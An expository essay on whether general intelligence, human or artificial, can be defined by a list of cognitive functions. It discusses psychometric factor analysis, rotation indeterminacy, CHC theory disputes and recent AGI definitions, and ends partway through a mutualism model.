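# Can general intelligence be defined by a list of cognitive functions?

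## What is a component definition, and what would make its list coherent?

A component definition defines intelligence as having a particular list of cognitive functions. A cognitive function is a kind of mental work, such as remembering or reasoning, described by what it achieves rather than by the brain tissue or computer program that does it. A typical list includes learning, memory, reasoning and abstraction (forming an idea that covers many cases by ignoring their differences). Psychologists have written such definitions for over a century to describe people. AI researchers now write them too, to specify what would count as artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with the generality of human intelligence, on some stated definition.

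Every such list depends on a decomposition, a division of intelligence into distinct functions. Psychologists have proposed many decompositions and have argued since at least 1921 over whether any of them is based on more than its author's taste.

### How published lists differ

The psychologist Linda Gottfredson wrote the closest thing to a standard definition of intelligence in the mid-1990s, for a *Wall Street Journal* statement that carried 52 signatures, according to *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence*. *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests* quotes the definition and reports that experts widely, though not unanimously, agree with it. It describes intelligence as a very general capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, learning quickly and learning from experience. The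 list does not mention memory, although the words "among other things" allow for more items.

Son and Hausman (2024), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, also report what they take to be a generally agreed notion, consisting of perceptual, problem-solving, reasoning, memory, language and numerical skills. Unlike the earlier summary, theirs includes memory and omits learning, planning and abstraction. The two summaries of what the field agrees on share only reasoning and problem solving.

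The best-known attempt to collect definitions of intelligence is the symposium *What is Intelligence?*. Sternberg and Detterman (1986) asked experts to each write an essay on the nature and measurement of intelligence, and published two dozen definitions. They were repeating an exercise from 1921, when the *Journal of Educational Psychology* put similar questions to fourteen investigators. Urbina and Dillon (2024) compare the two in *Intelligence*. Most of the 1921 contributors equated intelligence with one or more specific abilities. By 1986, some contributors looked to the nervous system and others to motivation or the demands of the environment, and the organisers used 55 categories or combinations of categories to classify the 24 definitions. The psychologist Arthur Jensen (1987), in *Psychometric g as a Focus of Concerted Research Effort*, complained that there were about as many conceptions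 of intelligence as experts, and scarcely more consensus than 65 years before.

Sternberg and Kaufman write in *Human Abilities* that the ability to learn and the ability to adapt to one's environment remained important from one symposium to the next, and that the new emphasis in 1986 was metacognition, the understanding and control of one's own thinking. *Integrating Diverse Points of View on Intelligence* goes further and treats adaptation as the common purpose of abstract thinking, judgment and learning.

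But agreement on a purpose does not determine which functions belong on the list. In the 1921 symposium, Lewis Terman borrowed an objection from the German psychologist Ernst Meumann: defining intelligence as general adaptability does not help anyone judge the value of different kinds of adaptation. Terman proposed first finding out what the world demands of intelligence, then analysing which mental functions meet those demands. Component definitions can be written this way, but two people who start with different demands in mind will produce different lists.

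### Three things a component can be

Some of the disagreement arises because "component", like "ability" and "faculty", can mean a capacity that shows in behaviour, a dimension on which people differ, or a mechanism inside the person or machine. Each of these needs a different kind of evidence.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions (such as planning and inhibition), and two composites, problem solving and social cognition. It proposes testing an AI system and a sample of adults on the same tasks for each faculty, measuring what the system accomplishes, not how it does so.

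Robert Sternberg, who co-edited the 1986 volume, had earlier used "component" in a different sense. One part of the theory in his *Toward a triarchic theory of human intelligence* (1984) covers components as information-processing mechanisms, the mental steps a person takes to get from a problem to an answer.

Dimensions come from the statistics of testing, in which the same people take a set of tests, called a battery. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two sets of scores go together. It is near 1 when the people who do best on one test also do best on the other, and near 0 when a score on one does not help predict a score on the other. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding now known as the positive manifold. The correlations can be large. In *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures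 for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, a chapter for the OECD, Kyllonen gives the example of the organisation's own school tests, where scores in mathematics, reading, science and problem solving correlate at 0.8 to 0.9.

Researchers account for such a pattern by positing a factor, an unobserved variable that several tests share. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor, and the squared loading is the proportion of the variance (the spread) in the test's scores that the factor accounts for. In a six-test example in Jensen's *The g Factor*, the squared loadings add up to 3.77. Dividing by six shows that the factor accounts for about 63 percent of the total variance. A factor on which every test in a battery loads positively is called a general factor, which psychologists write as *g*.

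The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC theory, organizes the factors that psychologists have extracted from many test batteries into three layers, with g at the top, roughly ten broad abilities below it, and about eighty narrow abilities at the base. One broad ability is fluid reasoning, the ability to solve new problems that learned procedures can't solve. Others cover acquired knowledge, memory, visual and auditory processing, and speed.

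Factors of this kind exist only where people differ. If every adult could repeat exactly seven digits, a digit test would correlate with nothing and yield no factor, even though people would be helpless if they could not hold a number in mind. Terman used nearly the same reasoning to keep perception off his list. He observed that a person with an intellectual disability may see, hear and ride a bicycle about as well as a genius, and concluded that the important intellectual differences must lie elsewhere. That is a reasonable claim about differences, but it does not justify leaving perception out of a list of capacities, and Burnell and colleagues put perception first in theirs.

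Memory shows how much the three meanings can differ. As a capacity, memory is the ability to retain information over time, and we can measure how much a person or system retains, for how long and how accurately. Burnell and colleagues deliberately leave out the division into short-term and long-term memory because they say it describes mechanisms of the human brain that an AI system may not share.

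Memory, as a dimension, is a factor inferred from test scores. The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed 460 sets of test data and found that scores on tasks such as repeating a string of digits, learning arbitrary pairs and recalling lists correlate closely enough to support a memory factor. Kyllonen doubts that this factor is memory in the everyday sense. Unlike fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge, it has not shown an independent relation to educational outcomes, and it may reflect performance on psychologists' odd, arbitrary tasks. Even the digit tasks seem to involve different abilities, since repeating a string backwards appears to rely more on working memory, which is the holding and manipulating of information for a task, than repeating it forwards does.

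ACT-R, a computer simulation of human problem solving, illustrates memory as a mechanism. Its designers gave it one store for facts and another for rules of action.

None of these findings implies another. An AI system that answers history questions by searching the internet has shown a capacity, but its answers don't show whether it stores facts internally (Burnell and colleagues raise this case as a problem for their own tests). Carroll's factor shows that people who do well on one memory task tend to do well on others. This could be because a single memory store is larger in some people, or because some people concentrate better on dull material, and the factor is consistent with both explanations. Even if everyone has two stores, as in ACT-R, people with a good memory for facts may or may not have a good memory for skills.

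Sternberg later lost confidence in inferring mechanisms from scores. *The Search for the Elusive Basic Processes Underlying Human Intelligence* gives three reasons: measures of processing correlate only moderately at best with measures of intelligence, the correlations do not show which causes which, and even if researchers had found a basic process, no empirical test would show that it was basic.

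The distinction matters for the other current list of ten. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult, and break this down into ten domains. Three of them cover memory: working memory, long-term storage and long-term retrieval. The others are speed, visual processing, auditory processing, on-the-spot reasoning, mathematics, literacy (reading and writing) and general knowledge. They derive these domains from CHC theory, test AI systems with tasks adapted from human test batteries, and weight each domain at ten percent of a single score. This turns a list that psychologists obtained by studying how people differ into a checklist of what a machine must be able to do. That step may be sound, but it needs a separate argument because the evidence for CHC theory does not cover it.

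### Why people want lists

The alternative to a list that psychologists have most often fallen back on is to define intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Edwin Boring offered this definition half-seriously in 1923, and Urbina and Dillon report that many of his colleagues worked as if it were true, for want of anything better. It is worse than a list because it doesn't help anyone decide what to put in the test. With a list, test designers can start from the functions and then choose tasks for each. Kyllonen gives this as the advantage of starting from human abilities when testing machines, since it justifies the choice of tasks.

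"AGI" is at least as vague as "intelligence", and Hendrycks and colleagues complain that the criteria for it shift each time an AI system masters something. If the list of cognitive functions is public, anyone can check a system against it, and a critic has to name the item that is wrong or missing.

Unlike a single grade, a list also shows where a system is weak. Suppose an AI assistant gives an outdated answer about a company's rules. It may never have taken in the new rule when someone stated it, or it may have taken it in and lost it a week later. Burnell and colleagues count the first as a failure of learning and the second as a failure of memory, and an engineer would repair them differently.

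### What a coherent list would need

To be a coherent definition, a list must have distinct items, leave out nothing essential, give a reason why its items belong together, and include a rule for how much of each a system needs. Kyllonen asks for something close to the first two conditions when he says that an ideal list would be comprehensive but parsimonious, with minimal overlap between abilities.

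Components can be distinct and still be related. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement* (1921), Thorndike pointed out that accuracy in perception, memory and inference never correlate perfectly, even when all three concern the same material, which is some reason to treat them as distinct. He also guessed that people sorting human behaviour into intellect, character, skill and so on would agree in perhaps ninety percent of cases, but very seldom if they had to make the division absolute. A definition can still work with somewhat blurred boundaries. It is a more serious problem when one item contains others, because the same strength or weakness then counts twice. Burnell and colleagues label problem solving and social cognition as composites of other faculties, and they concede that learning and memory may be hard to separate in tests.

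Whether a list is missing anything essential depends on what it is for. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed, while Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, though they still want evaluators to measure it. Burnell and colleagues also offer a standard that could be used to judge such choices. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most humans can do. Calling this a hypothesis seems right, because it could turn out to be false.

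A component definition needs a principle that explains why its items belong together. Usefulness for intellectual work is too broad, because it would include eye muscles as well as reasoning. Thorndike remarked that a great scholar's achievement may owe something to eye muscles that make reading a pastime. The two AI frameworks disagree about whether to include motor control. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators, while Burnell and colleagues count the control of a body or a robot arm as part of generation.

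A component definition also raises the question of how much of each function is required. An aggregation rule is a formula that turns scores on several functions into one score. Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted scores and reserve the word AGI for 100 percent, so a system must have everything on the list to qualify. Below 100 percent, a gain in mathematics can make up for a loss in memory, and two very different systems can receive the same score. Burnell and colleagues instead report a profile that shows, for each faculty, what share of the human sample the system outperforms.

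### Underdetermined choices and arbitrary ones

Jensen concluded from the symposia that researchers should give up the word "intelligence". In *The g Factor* he calls it either undefinable or arbitrarily defined, and proposes studying g instead. James Flynn, a political scientist known for his work on rising IQ scores, thought this was a mistake. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), he grants that scientific theories need measurable concepts but insists that intelligence still needs to be defined, on two levels.

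Jensen conflates the complaint that a choice is underdetermined with the complaint that it is arbitrary. A choice is underdetermined when the evidence narrows it but does not settle it, and arbitrary when there is no better reason for it than for the alternatives. Disagreement among experts is at most a sign of underdetermination, because experts can disagree even when some of them have better reasons, or when they are answering different questions.

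Two treatments of memory illustrate this. Kyllonen and Hendrycks and colleagues both start from the CHC tradition. Kyllonen suggests that a test for AI could omit the general memory factor, and he also sees little use for auditory perception or processing speed. Hendrycks and colleagues include close counterparts of all three, weighted at ten percent each. The data on human abilities leave this choice open, but the purpose of the list largely settles it. Kyllonen was advising a project on the skills that future jobs will require, and he argues that technology reduces the need to memorise arbitrary strings. Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a machine matches an educated adult, who can learn a new fact and still remember it days later.

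The equal weights are harder to defend in this way. Hendrycks and colleagues say they weight the domains equally to prioritise breadth. That is a reason not to give reasoning seventy percent, but it doesn't explain why ten percent is better than eight or twelve. Memory also takes up three of the ten domains, so it gets three times the weight of reasoning without any argument that it matters three times as much.

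A better reason might be predictive value. Thorndike held that the weight of each element in a test should depend on how well it helps to predict what the score is meant to predict, and he warned that a badly weighted addition could make the prediction worse. Applying this to AI systems would require knowing how much each function contributes to performance on practical tasks, and Burnell and colleagues say that the empirical work to show this has yet to be done.

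## Can test scores show which components there are?

Psychologists who want to base a list on more than their own preferences have mostly used factor analysis, a family of methods for deriving factors from correlations among test scores. Charles Spearman, Louis Thurstone, J. P. Guilford and John Carroll all relied on it. Spearman arrived at one general ability, Thurstone at seven separate ones, Guilford at a scheme of 120 abilities, and Carroll at a three-layer hierarchy. Some of the disagreement arose because they used different tests and tested different people. But they could also have disagreed about the same table of scores, for reasons that take a little algebra to explain.

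### From scores to factors

Suppose several hundred people take two verbal tests, say vocabulary and proverbs, and two spatial tests, say mental rotation and paper folding. The analyst rescales the scores on each test to have mean 0 and variance 1, then calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The square table of these correlations is called the correlation matrix. Suppose the two verbal tests correlate at 0.80, as do the two spatial tests, and each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at 0.64.

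The factor model treats each person's score on a test as a sum:

score = (loading on factor 1 × standing on factor 1) + (loading on factor 2 × standing on factor 2) + specific part

A person's standing on a factor is how far above or below average they are on it. A person has the same standing whatever the test, and a test's loadings are the same for everyone who takes it. The specific part is whatever a test does not share with the other tests, including measurement error. In the simplest version, the factors have a variance of 1 and do not correlate with each other, and the specific parts do not correlate with the factors or with each other.

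It follows from these assumptions that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on factor 1 plus the product of their loadings on factor 2. Matrix notation puts this more compactly. If R is the correlation matrix, L the table of loadings (one row per test, one column per factor), L′ the same table with rows and columns swapped, and Ψ a table with the variances of the specific parts on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then

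R = LL′ + Ψ

Only the correlation matrix R comes from the data. The analyst chooses the number of factors, and a computer finds the loadings and specific variances that reproduce R as closely as possible, for instance by minimizing the squared differences between the actual and reproduced correlations. The analyst then looks at which tests load highly on each factor, decides what those tests have in common, and names the factor accordingly.

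In one solution for the four tests, both verbal tests load 0.8 on factor 1 and 0.4 on factor 2, and both spatial tests load 0.4 on factor 1 and 0.8 on factor 2. The correlation is then 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80 within each pair and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.64 across pairs. Each test has a specific variance of 0.20. The fit is perfect, and the obvious names for the factors are "verbal" and "spatial".

### One set of correlations, several sets of factors

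The trouble is that other loadings fit equally well. Let T be an orthogonal matrix, which means that T multiplied by T′ gives the identity matrix I (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). Geometrically, multiplying by T rotates the axes that the factors define. Now replace L by LT:

(LT)(LT)′ = LTT′L′ = LIL′ = LL′

Rotating the factors changes neither the reproduced correlations nor the specific variances. With two or more factors, infinitely many rotations fit the data equally well.

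If the analyst rotates the axes in the example by 45 degrees, all four tests load 0.85 on one factor. On the other factor, the verbal tests load 0.28 and the spatial tests −0.28. The natural names for the factors are now "general ability" and "a contrast between verbal and spatial". The squares of the unrounded loadings are 0.72 and 0.08, so the correlation between tests in the same pair is still 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80, and the correlation between tests in different pairs is still 0.72 − 0.08 = 0.64.

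Testing more people would not show which solution is right, because both predict the same scores and differ only in the components that make up those scores. For someone one unit above average on the verbal factor and one unit below average on the spatial factor, the unrotated solution predicts a verbal test score of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, before adding the part specific to that test. After rotation, this person is at 0 on the general factor and 1.41 on the contrast, so the predicted score is 0.28 × 1.41, which is again 0.4.

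There are further possibilities if the factors may correlate with each other, or if the analyst uses more factors than necessary. All of these descriptions give exactly 0.80 within pairs and 0.64 across them:

| Description | Loadings of the verbal tests | Loadings of the spatial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrelated verbal and spatial factors | 0.80 verbal, 0.40 spatial | 0.40 verbal, 0.80 spatial |
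| General factor and contrast | 0.85 general, 0.28 contrast | 0.85 general, −0.28 contrast |
| Verbal and spatial factors that correlate at 0.80 | 0.89 verbal, 0 spatial | 0 verbal, 0.89 spatial |
| General factor with separate verbal and spatial factors | 0.80 general, 0.40 verbal | 0.80 general, 0.40 spatial |

The correlations can't determine which of the four descriptions in the table is right, but they rule out many others. Spearman showed that if a single factor accounts for all the correlations among four tests, then multiplying the correlations of two separate pairs gives the same answer however the tests are paired. Pairing verbal with verbal and spatial with spatial gives 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, while pairing each verbal test with a spatial one gives 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.41, so one general factor is not enough. Two uncorrelated factors also fail if each test depends on only one of them,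 because the correlations between verbal and spatial tests would then be zero.

### How the four lists came apart

A single factor nearly fits Spearman's first data. His 1904 table covers classics, French, English, mathematics, pitch discrimination and music. Classics has a loading of 0.958 on the general factor and French has 0.882, so the single-factor model predicts a correlation of 0.84 between them. The actual correlation was 0.83. For pitch discrimination and music, the model predicts 0.43, and the actual correlation was 0.40.

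In larger batteries of tests, a general factor turns up reliably, but some of the variation it leaves unexplained is shared between tests (Kovacs, 2016). Vocabulary, for example, correlates more strongly with reading comprehension than with mental rotation. Spearman at first replied that tests which correlate too strongly are not really distinct, but he later accepted, reluctantly, that some groups of tests have factors of their own.

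Thurstone allowed several factors from the start, so he had to decide where to put the axes. In *The Vectors of Mind* (1935) he proposed rotating them to "simple structure", a pattern in which each test loads on as few factors as possible and each factor has some high loadings and many near zero. One would expect this pattern if the mind has several distinct abilities and most tasks need only some of them. By 1938 he had a list of seven primary mental abilities.

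In the four-test example, simple structure favours the correlated verbal and spatial factors because half of their loadings are zero. Thurstone therefore had a reason to prefer one rotation, but it depends on an assumption about the mind that the correlations don't test. If nearly every task draws on nearly every ability, rotating the factors to produce zeros will hide that. Simple structure also leaves the correlation of 0.80 between the two factors unexplained. Explaining it with a more general factor leads to the last description in the table, which includes g. Thurstone's own work followed a similar course. His early solutions had as many as thirteen uncorrelated factors, which he took as a refutation of Spearman, but a reanalysis showed that g could account for the same results. He later let his factors correlate.

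Guilford (1967) says in *The Nature of Human Intelligence* that his theory, a classification of abilities, also grew out of factor analysis. He admits that a book might seem premature when the theory "has not been tested in all its aspects". *Structure-of-Intellect Factors and Their Tests, 1966* lists five operations (cognition, memory, divergent production, convergent production and evaluation), six products (such as classes and relations) and four kinds of content (figural, symbolic, semantic and behavioural). Each combination is a separate ability, so memory for semantic relations is one ability and memory for figural relations is another. This gives 120 abilities, and a later version had 150.

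John Horn, a student of the psychologist Raymond Cattell, attacked the evidence for this scheme in a 1973 paper with J. R. Knapp, *On the subjective character of the empirical base of Guilford's structure of intellect model*. *The Cambridge Handbook of Intelligence* also lists a 1974 sequel, *Thirty wrongs do not make a right*.

Rotation can make such evidence subjective. An analyst who expects a certain pattern can turn the axes until the loadings match it as closely as possible. With two uncorrelated factors there is only one angle to choose, but with fifteen there are 105, so a fairly good match may mean little. Even in the four-test example, someone who believes in g and someone who believes in separate verbal and spatial abilities could each rotate the axes to get the answer they expect. To show that a match means something, an analyst would have to find out how closely the same scores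 can be made to match patterns that nobody believes in.

Confirmatory factor analysis removes much of this freedom. The analyst states beforehand which tests load on which factors and fixes the other loadings at zero. Rotating the axes would generally make some of those loadings nonzero, so the analyst can no longer rotate them freely, and the model can fail to fit the data. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) applied a method of this kind to seven datasets from Guilford's own research. Models with uncorrelated factors did not fit. When the factors were allowed to correlate, Guilford's model fitted better than the one alternative tested.

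That is a better result for Guilford than the title of Horn and Knapp's paper suggests, although the data did not support the uncorrelated version of his scheme. But it shows only that his scheme fit better than one rival, on data from tests designed around the classification. A confirmatory model can fit better than the alternatives it is compared with and may still fit no better than a model that nobody tried. The last two descriptions in the table both have fixed zeros, and no test of fit could distinguish between them.

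### Which tests, and how many factors

Even if all analysts agreed on a rule for rotation, they could get different lists of components, because they would still have to choose the tests and the number of factors.

If we remove the paper-folding test from the example, the three remaining correlations are 0.80 between the verbal tests and 0.64 between each verbal test and mental rotation. A single factor now fits perfectly, with loadings of 0.89, 0.89 and 0.72. The spatial factor has disappeared, though people's spatial ability hasn't changed. Only one spatial test is left, so whatever was distinctively spatial about it is now treated as specific to that test. The general factor has also changed. In the full battery, the verbal and spatial tests could load equally on it, at 0.80 each, but now the verbal tests load more heavily. Carroll had something like this in mind when he wrote that a higher-order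 factor takes its colour or flavour from its ingredients.

The same thing happens with real test batteries. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) compares two analyses of successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, one covering 29 tests and one covering 46. Two of the tests, recognizing pictures and identifying incomplete ones, load on a visual factor in the smaller set but load weakly on a factor for learning and long-term memory in the larger set. The first explanation McGrew suggests is that the larger set contained stronger spatial tests, which came to define the visual factor. So whether recognizing a picture counts as "vision" or "memory" can depend on which other tests are in the battery.

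There is no agreed rule for the number of factors either. Statistical procedures for choosing the number often give different answers, and analysts also use judgment. In *Just one g*, Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) tried several numbers of factors for one test battery and settled on five, because that solution fitted closely and was the easiest to interpret. This is sensible, but how easy a solution is to interpret depends partly on the analyst's ideas about the mind.

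Whether test scores show speed as one component or two depends on the type of model. In 2003, McGrew and Carroll analysed the scores of 1,618 people aged 14 to 19 on 46 tests and found g and nine other factors. In 2022, McGrew fitted a confirmatory model to the same scores and found g and ten other factors, because speed had split into cognitive speed and academic speed. In two further models of the same data, the two kinds of speed were negatively correlated. McGrew judged this untenable and merged them again. Seven or eight of the factors would probably appear in almost any reasonable analysis.

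The list of broad abilities is also still unsettled. Bryan (2020) reports that researchers have been considering adding more and more mental abilities, which makes the whole set harder to assess efficiently.

### Agreement on g and disagreement about the parts

If the choice of tests matters so much, every battery might have its own g. Horn thought each one did, and rejected g altogether for that reason.

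Some of the evidence against him is weaker than it looks. Johnson and colleagues describe a study by Ree and Earles, who extracted g from one set of tests by several methods and found that the resulting scores correlated at 0.930 to 0.999. But Wilks proved in 1938 that two weighted sums of the same variables will correlate at close to 1 when there are many variables, they all correlate positively and all the weights are positive. We can therefore learn very little about intelligence from these high correlations. A study by R. L. Thorndike (not the Thorndike who contributed to the 1921 symposium) is more informative. He placed each of 17 tests in six different batteries and checked whether tests with high g loadings in one battery also had high loadings in the others. The loadings correlated at 0.52 to 0.94 across batteries, with a median of 0.83.

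Johnson and colleagues ran a harder test with 436 adults, mostly twins who had grown up apart, along with spouses and relatives. Over a week of assessment, each person took three batteries that different psychologists had designed around different ideas of intelligence: 14 tests from the Comprehensive Ability Battery, 17 from an extended Hawaii Battery, and the 11 tests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. No test appeared in more than one battery. Johnson and colleagues extracted a g from each battery separately, and the correlations between the three were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the exercise with five batteries and reached the same conclusion.

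These correlations are between factors, estimated free of measurement error, so a person's actual IQ scores on the three batteries would agree less closely. Still, the result means that anyone who wants to rank people on g can use any broad and varied battery, and it is strong evidence against the idea that g is whatever the test designer put in. It does not show what produces g, because several different causal accounts predict a positive manifold.

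Test scores do not help much in choosing a list of components. Johnson and colleagues had to group the tests in each of three batteries into factors before they could extract g, and the factors differed between batteries. The Comprehensive Ability Battery gave numerical reasoning, figural reasoning, perceptual fluency, memory and verbal ability. The Hawaii Battery gave logical reasoning, spatial ability, fluency, visual memory and patterns. For the Wechsler scale, they used the standard factors of verbal comprehension, freedom from distraction and perceptual organization. The Hawaii Battery has no verbal factor, and its vocabulary test loads on logical reasoning. Memory is a factor in the Comprehensive Ability Battery, but the Hawaii Battery has only visual memory, and the Wechsler scale has no factor named for memory. "Learning" and "abstraction" are on many component lists but are not among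 the thirteen factors.

The same data also count against keeping only g. When Johnson and colleagues removed the thirteen factors and left just a g for each battery, the model fitted much worse. They estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they say the rest should not be dismissed as noise, since some of it correlates across batteries. Word knowledge, memory span and processing speed are among the abilities that show these correlations. So there are components besides g, and some of them recur, but the boundaries between them differ from battery to battery.

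People who accept g can still disagree about the main divisions below it. Johnson and Bouchard (2005) treat the result from the three batteries as settling the argument about g, but argue against the theory that divides intelligence into fluid reasoning and crystallized ability (acquired knowledge and skill). One of their reasons is that the theory's originators expected genes to influence fluid reasoning more strongly, and studies have repeatedly failed to find this. In a rival model from the British psychologist Philip Vernon, the main division separates verbal and educational abilities from practical and spatial ones. Johnson (2007) describes comparisons of the two kinds of model on two large batteries and on a dataset that psychologists had earlier used to support the fluid-crystallized division.

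It is also unclear which component lies closest to g. Many psychologists assume it is fluid reasoning. *More than just 1 g* discusses the puzzle that fluid reasoning is often the broad factor closest to g, yet the individual tests with the highest g loadings tend to measure acquired knowledge. Johnson and colleagues found the same pattern in individual tests, where Raven's matrices, a pattern puzzle reputed to be the purest measure of g, loaded 0.67 and the three vocabulary tests loaded 0.81 or 0.82. In one of McGrew's models, acquired knowledge was closer to g even among the broad factors, at 0.89 against 0.83 for fluid reasoning. Someone who wanted to list the most important function first would therefore choose differently depending on which analysis they read.

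### The dispute over CHC theory

Carroll dealt with this variety by analysing all of his 460-odd datasets with the same procedure. He let the factors correlate, looked for more general factors above them, and then converted the result into a general factor with separate narrower ones, as in the last description in the table. Using one procedure removed differences in method as a source of disagreement. Carroll also did not design the batteries, so he could not have chosen the tests to suit his theory. A grouping that recurs across these datasets is therefore hard to attribute to one battery or one analyst.

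However, if Carroll's method is biased toward hierarchies, that bias will be present in all 460 analyses. Carroll seems to have been well aware of the limits of his methods. McGrew, who worked with him for many years, says that Carroll treated factor analysis as a mixture of art and science, and quotes him as allowing that g might be "a mathematical artifact".

McGrew's history shows that Cattell, Horn and Carroll did not agree on a theory, despite the name "Cattell-Horn-Carroll". Carroll put g at the top. Horn denied that g was a real ability and stopped at the broad factors. Cattell had believed in several general capacities instead of one. In 1999 Richard Woodcock, the psychologist behind the Woodcock-Johnson tests, got Horn and Carroll to accept the umbrella name because it was convenient for two test batteries then in development. Both men were soon annoyed that the name implied a consensus,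 and McGrew now recommends speaking of "CHC theories" in the plural.

Carroll's last analyses probably did not discredit Horn's position, although Carroll believed they did. A model in which the broad factors correlate freely will always fit at least as well as the same model with a g placed above them, because adding g only restricts what the correlations can be. A good fit for the model with g shows that g is consistent with the data, which Horn could accept while still holding that g is just a summary of the correlations. The disagreement affects which components a definition should list. The ten domains of Hendrycks and colleagues are close to Horn's version, with broad abilities and no separate entry for g, so Carroll would have said that the most important factor was missing.

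In 2019 several psychologists, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, published critiques of CHC theory. McGill and Dombrowski (2019) point out that the theory has been modified many times since 1997, and that a growing number of independent studies cast doubt on whether many modern tests measure the abilities that CHC theory assigns to them. Critics also complain that the theory explains little and makes few testable predictions. They further argue that some of the evidence for it is circular, because test designers used the theory to build successive editions of the Woodcock-Johnson battery, and researchers then used scores from those editions to confirm the theory. It is not surprising to find nine factors in the scores when the tests were written to measure nine abilities.

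McGrew accepts that this charge had some merit in the early years but calls it "now moot". One of his reasons is that CHC theory now belongs to the whole field, which has no bearing on whether the evidence for it is circular. His better reason is that studies using other batteries have found a good fit, as one of the critics concedes. The largest he mentions, *Beyond individual intelligence tests* (Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds, 2020), analysed six intelligence tests taken by nearly 4,000 young people. By McGrew's account, the results supported the CHC classification of all but one of the 66 subtests.

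This answers the narrow charge, because the support no longer comes from one battery. But McGrew also says that CHC theory has become the cornerstone for developing most major intelligence tests. To the extent that this is true of the six in the study, the support is still circular. Batteries developed independently of the theory would provide better evidence. The three in the study by Johnson and colleagues come closer, since they are all older than the CHC label (although Cattell co-designed one), and what their results agree on is g. Their broad factors resemble the CHC list in places, with something verbal and something spatial or perceptual in each battery, but nobody would reconstruct the list from them.

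Carroll drew a more modest conclusion from factors than many people who use his hierarchy. He thought factor analysis was most valuable for suggesting that processes differ. When scores on two tests do not correlate, or fall on different factors, he inferred that the underlying processes are probably different. He was much more cautious about inferring that the processes are the same when the scores do correlate. The inference from different factors is subject to the problem of rotation, since a rotation can put two tests on one factor or on two. The inference from a lack of correlation avoids this problem but rarely applies, because mental tests nearly always correlate. Bryan's meta-analysis of 61 articles found an average correlation of about 0.6 even among the broad abilities.

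## Why do different abilities go together?

People with large vocabularies also tend to be good at mentally rotating shapes, and although different test batteries may agree closely on g, that agreement does not explain why. The explanation matters for component definitions because it could justify putting several abilities on one list. If the abilities have a single cause, they belong together as its effects, and if they help each other grow, they belong together as parts of one system. But if they correlate only because psychologists cannot build a test that measures one thing at a time, they may not belong together at all.

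### Four mechanisms

Spearman thought different abilities go together because they have a common cause, a kind of mental energy that every mental task draws on and that people have in different amounts. Arthur Jensen also believed in a common cause, but he denied that g is a mental process like memory or learning. He thought it might be a property that affects all such processes, such as the speed of mental operations. On this view, people with faster brains do every mental task a little better, just as a faster chip speeds up every program on a computer.

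Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can appear without a general ability. In his sampling model, the mind has very many small, independent elements, which he called bonds, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap.

The third explanation, called mutualism, comes from ecology and is that abilities sustain one another. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies help the child use short-term memory more efficiently. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues illustrated the idea in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* with an imagined survey of lakes in which water quality, the number of fish and the diversity of plants all correlate. Factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but biologists would expect the correlations to arise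 from the parts of each ecosystem sustaining one another rather than from a single substance.

*Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016) gives Thomson's idea more structure by distinguishing processes that serve one kind of content, such as words or shapes, from executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind and ignoring distractions. Many more kinds of test require executive processes, so these make up most of the overlap between a verbal and a spatial test. This overlap is still not a general ability because, according to *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, no single process is necessary for every item on every test.

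Process overlap theory also differs from Thomson's model in how the processes combine. Frischkorn and von Bastian (2021), in *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, explain that a strength in one verbal process can make up for a weakness in another, so their contributions add; executive processes cannot replace each other, so their contributions multiply. Suppose a puzzle needs two executive processes, and someone carries out one successfully 90 percent of the time and the other 50 percent. They will get through both 45 percent of the time, and perfecting the stronger process would raise this only to 50 percent. The weaker process is a bottleneck on any test that needs it.

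### One correlation from three models

Suppose that vocabulary and mental rotation correlate at 0.55. The first three explanations can all produce this number.

With a common cause, suppose that both tests load 0.74 on g. The correlation is the product of the loadings:

0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55

For the sampling model, suppose there are N independent elements, each with a variance of 1 across people, and that a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. Vocabulary uses a random 60 percent of them and mental rotation a random 50 percent. About 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 percent of the elements will then be in both tests. Only these shared elements make the scores vary together, so the covariance (the correlation before rescaling) is 0.3N. The variances of the two scores are 0.6N and 0.5N. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

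0.3N / √(0.6N × 0.5N) = √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.55

The mutualism model describes growth over time. For two abilities at levels x₁ and x₂, the first grows at the rate

dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁Mx₁x₂/K₁

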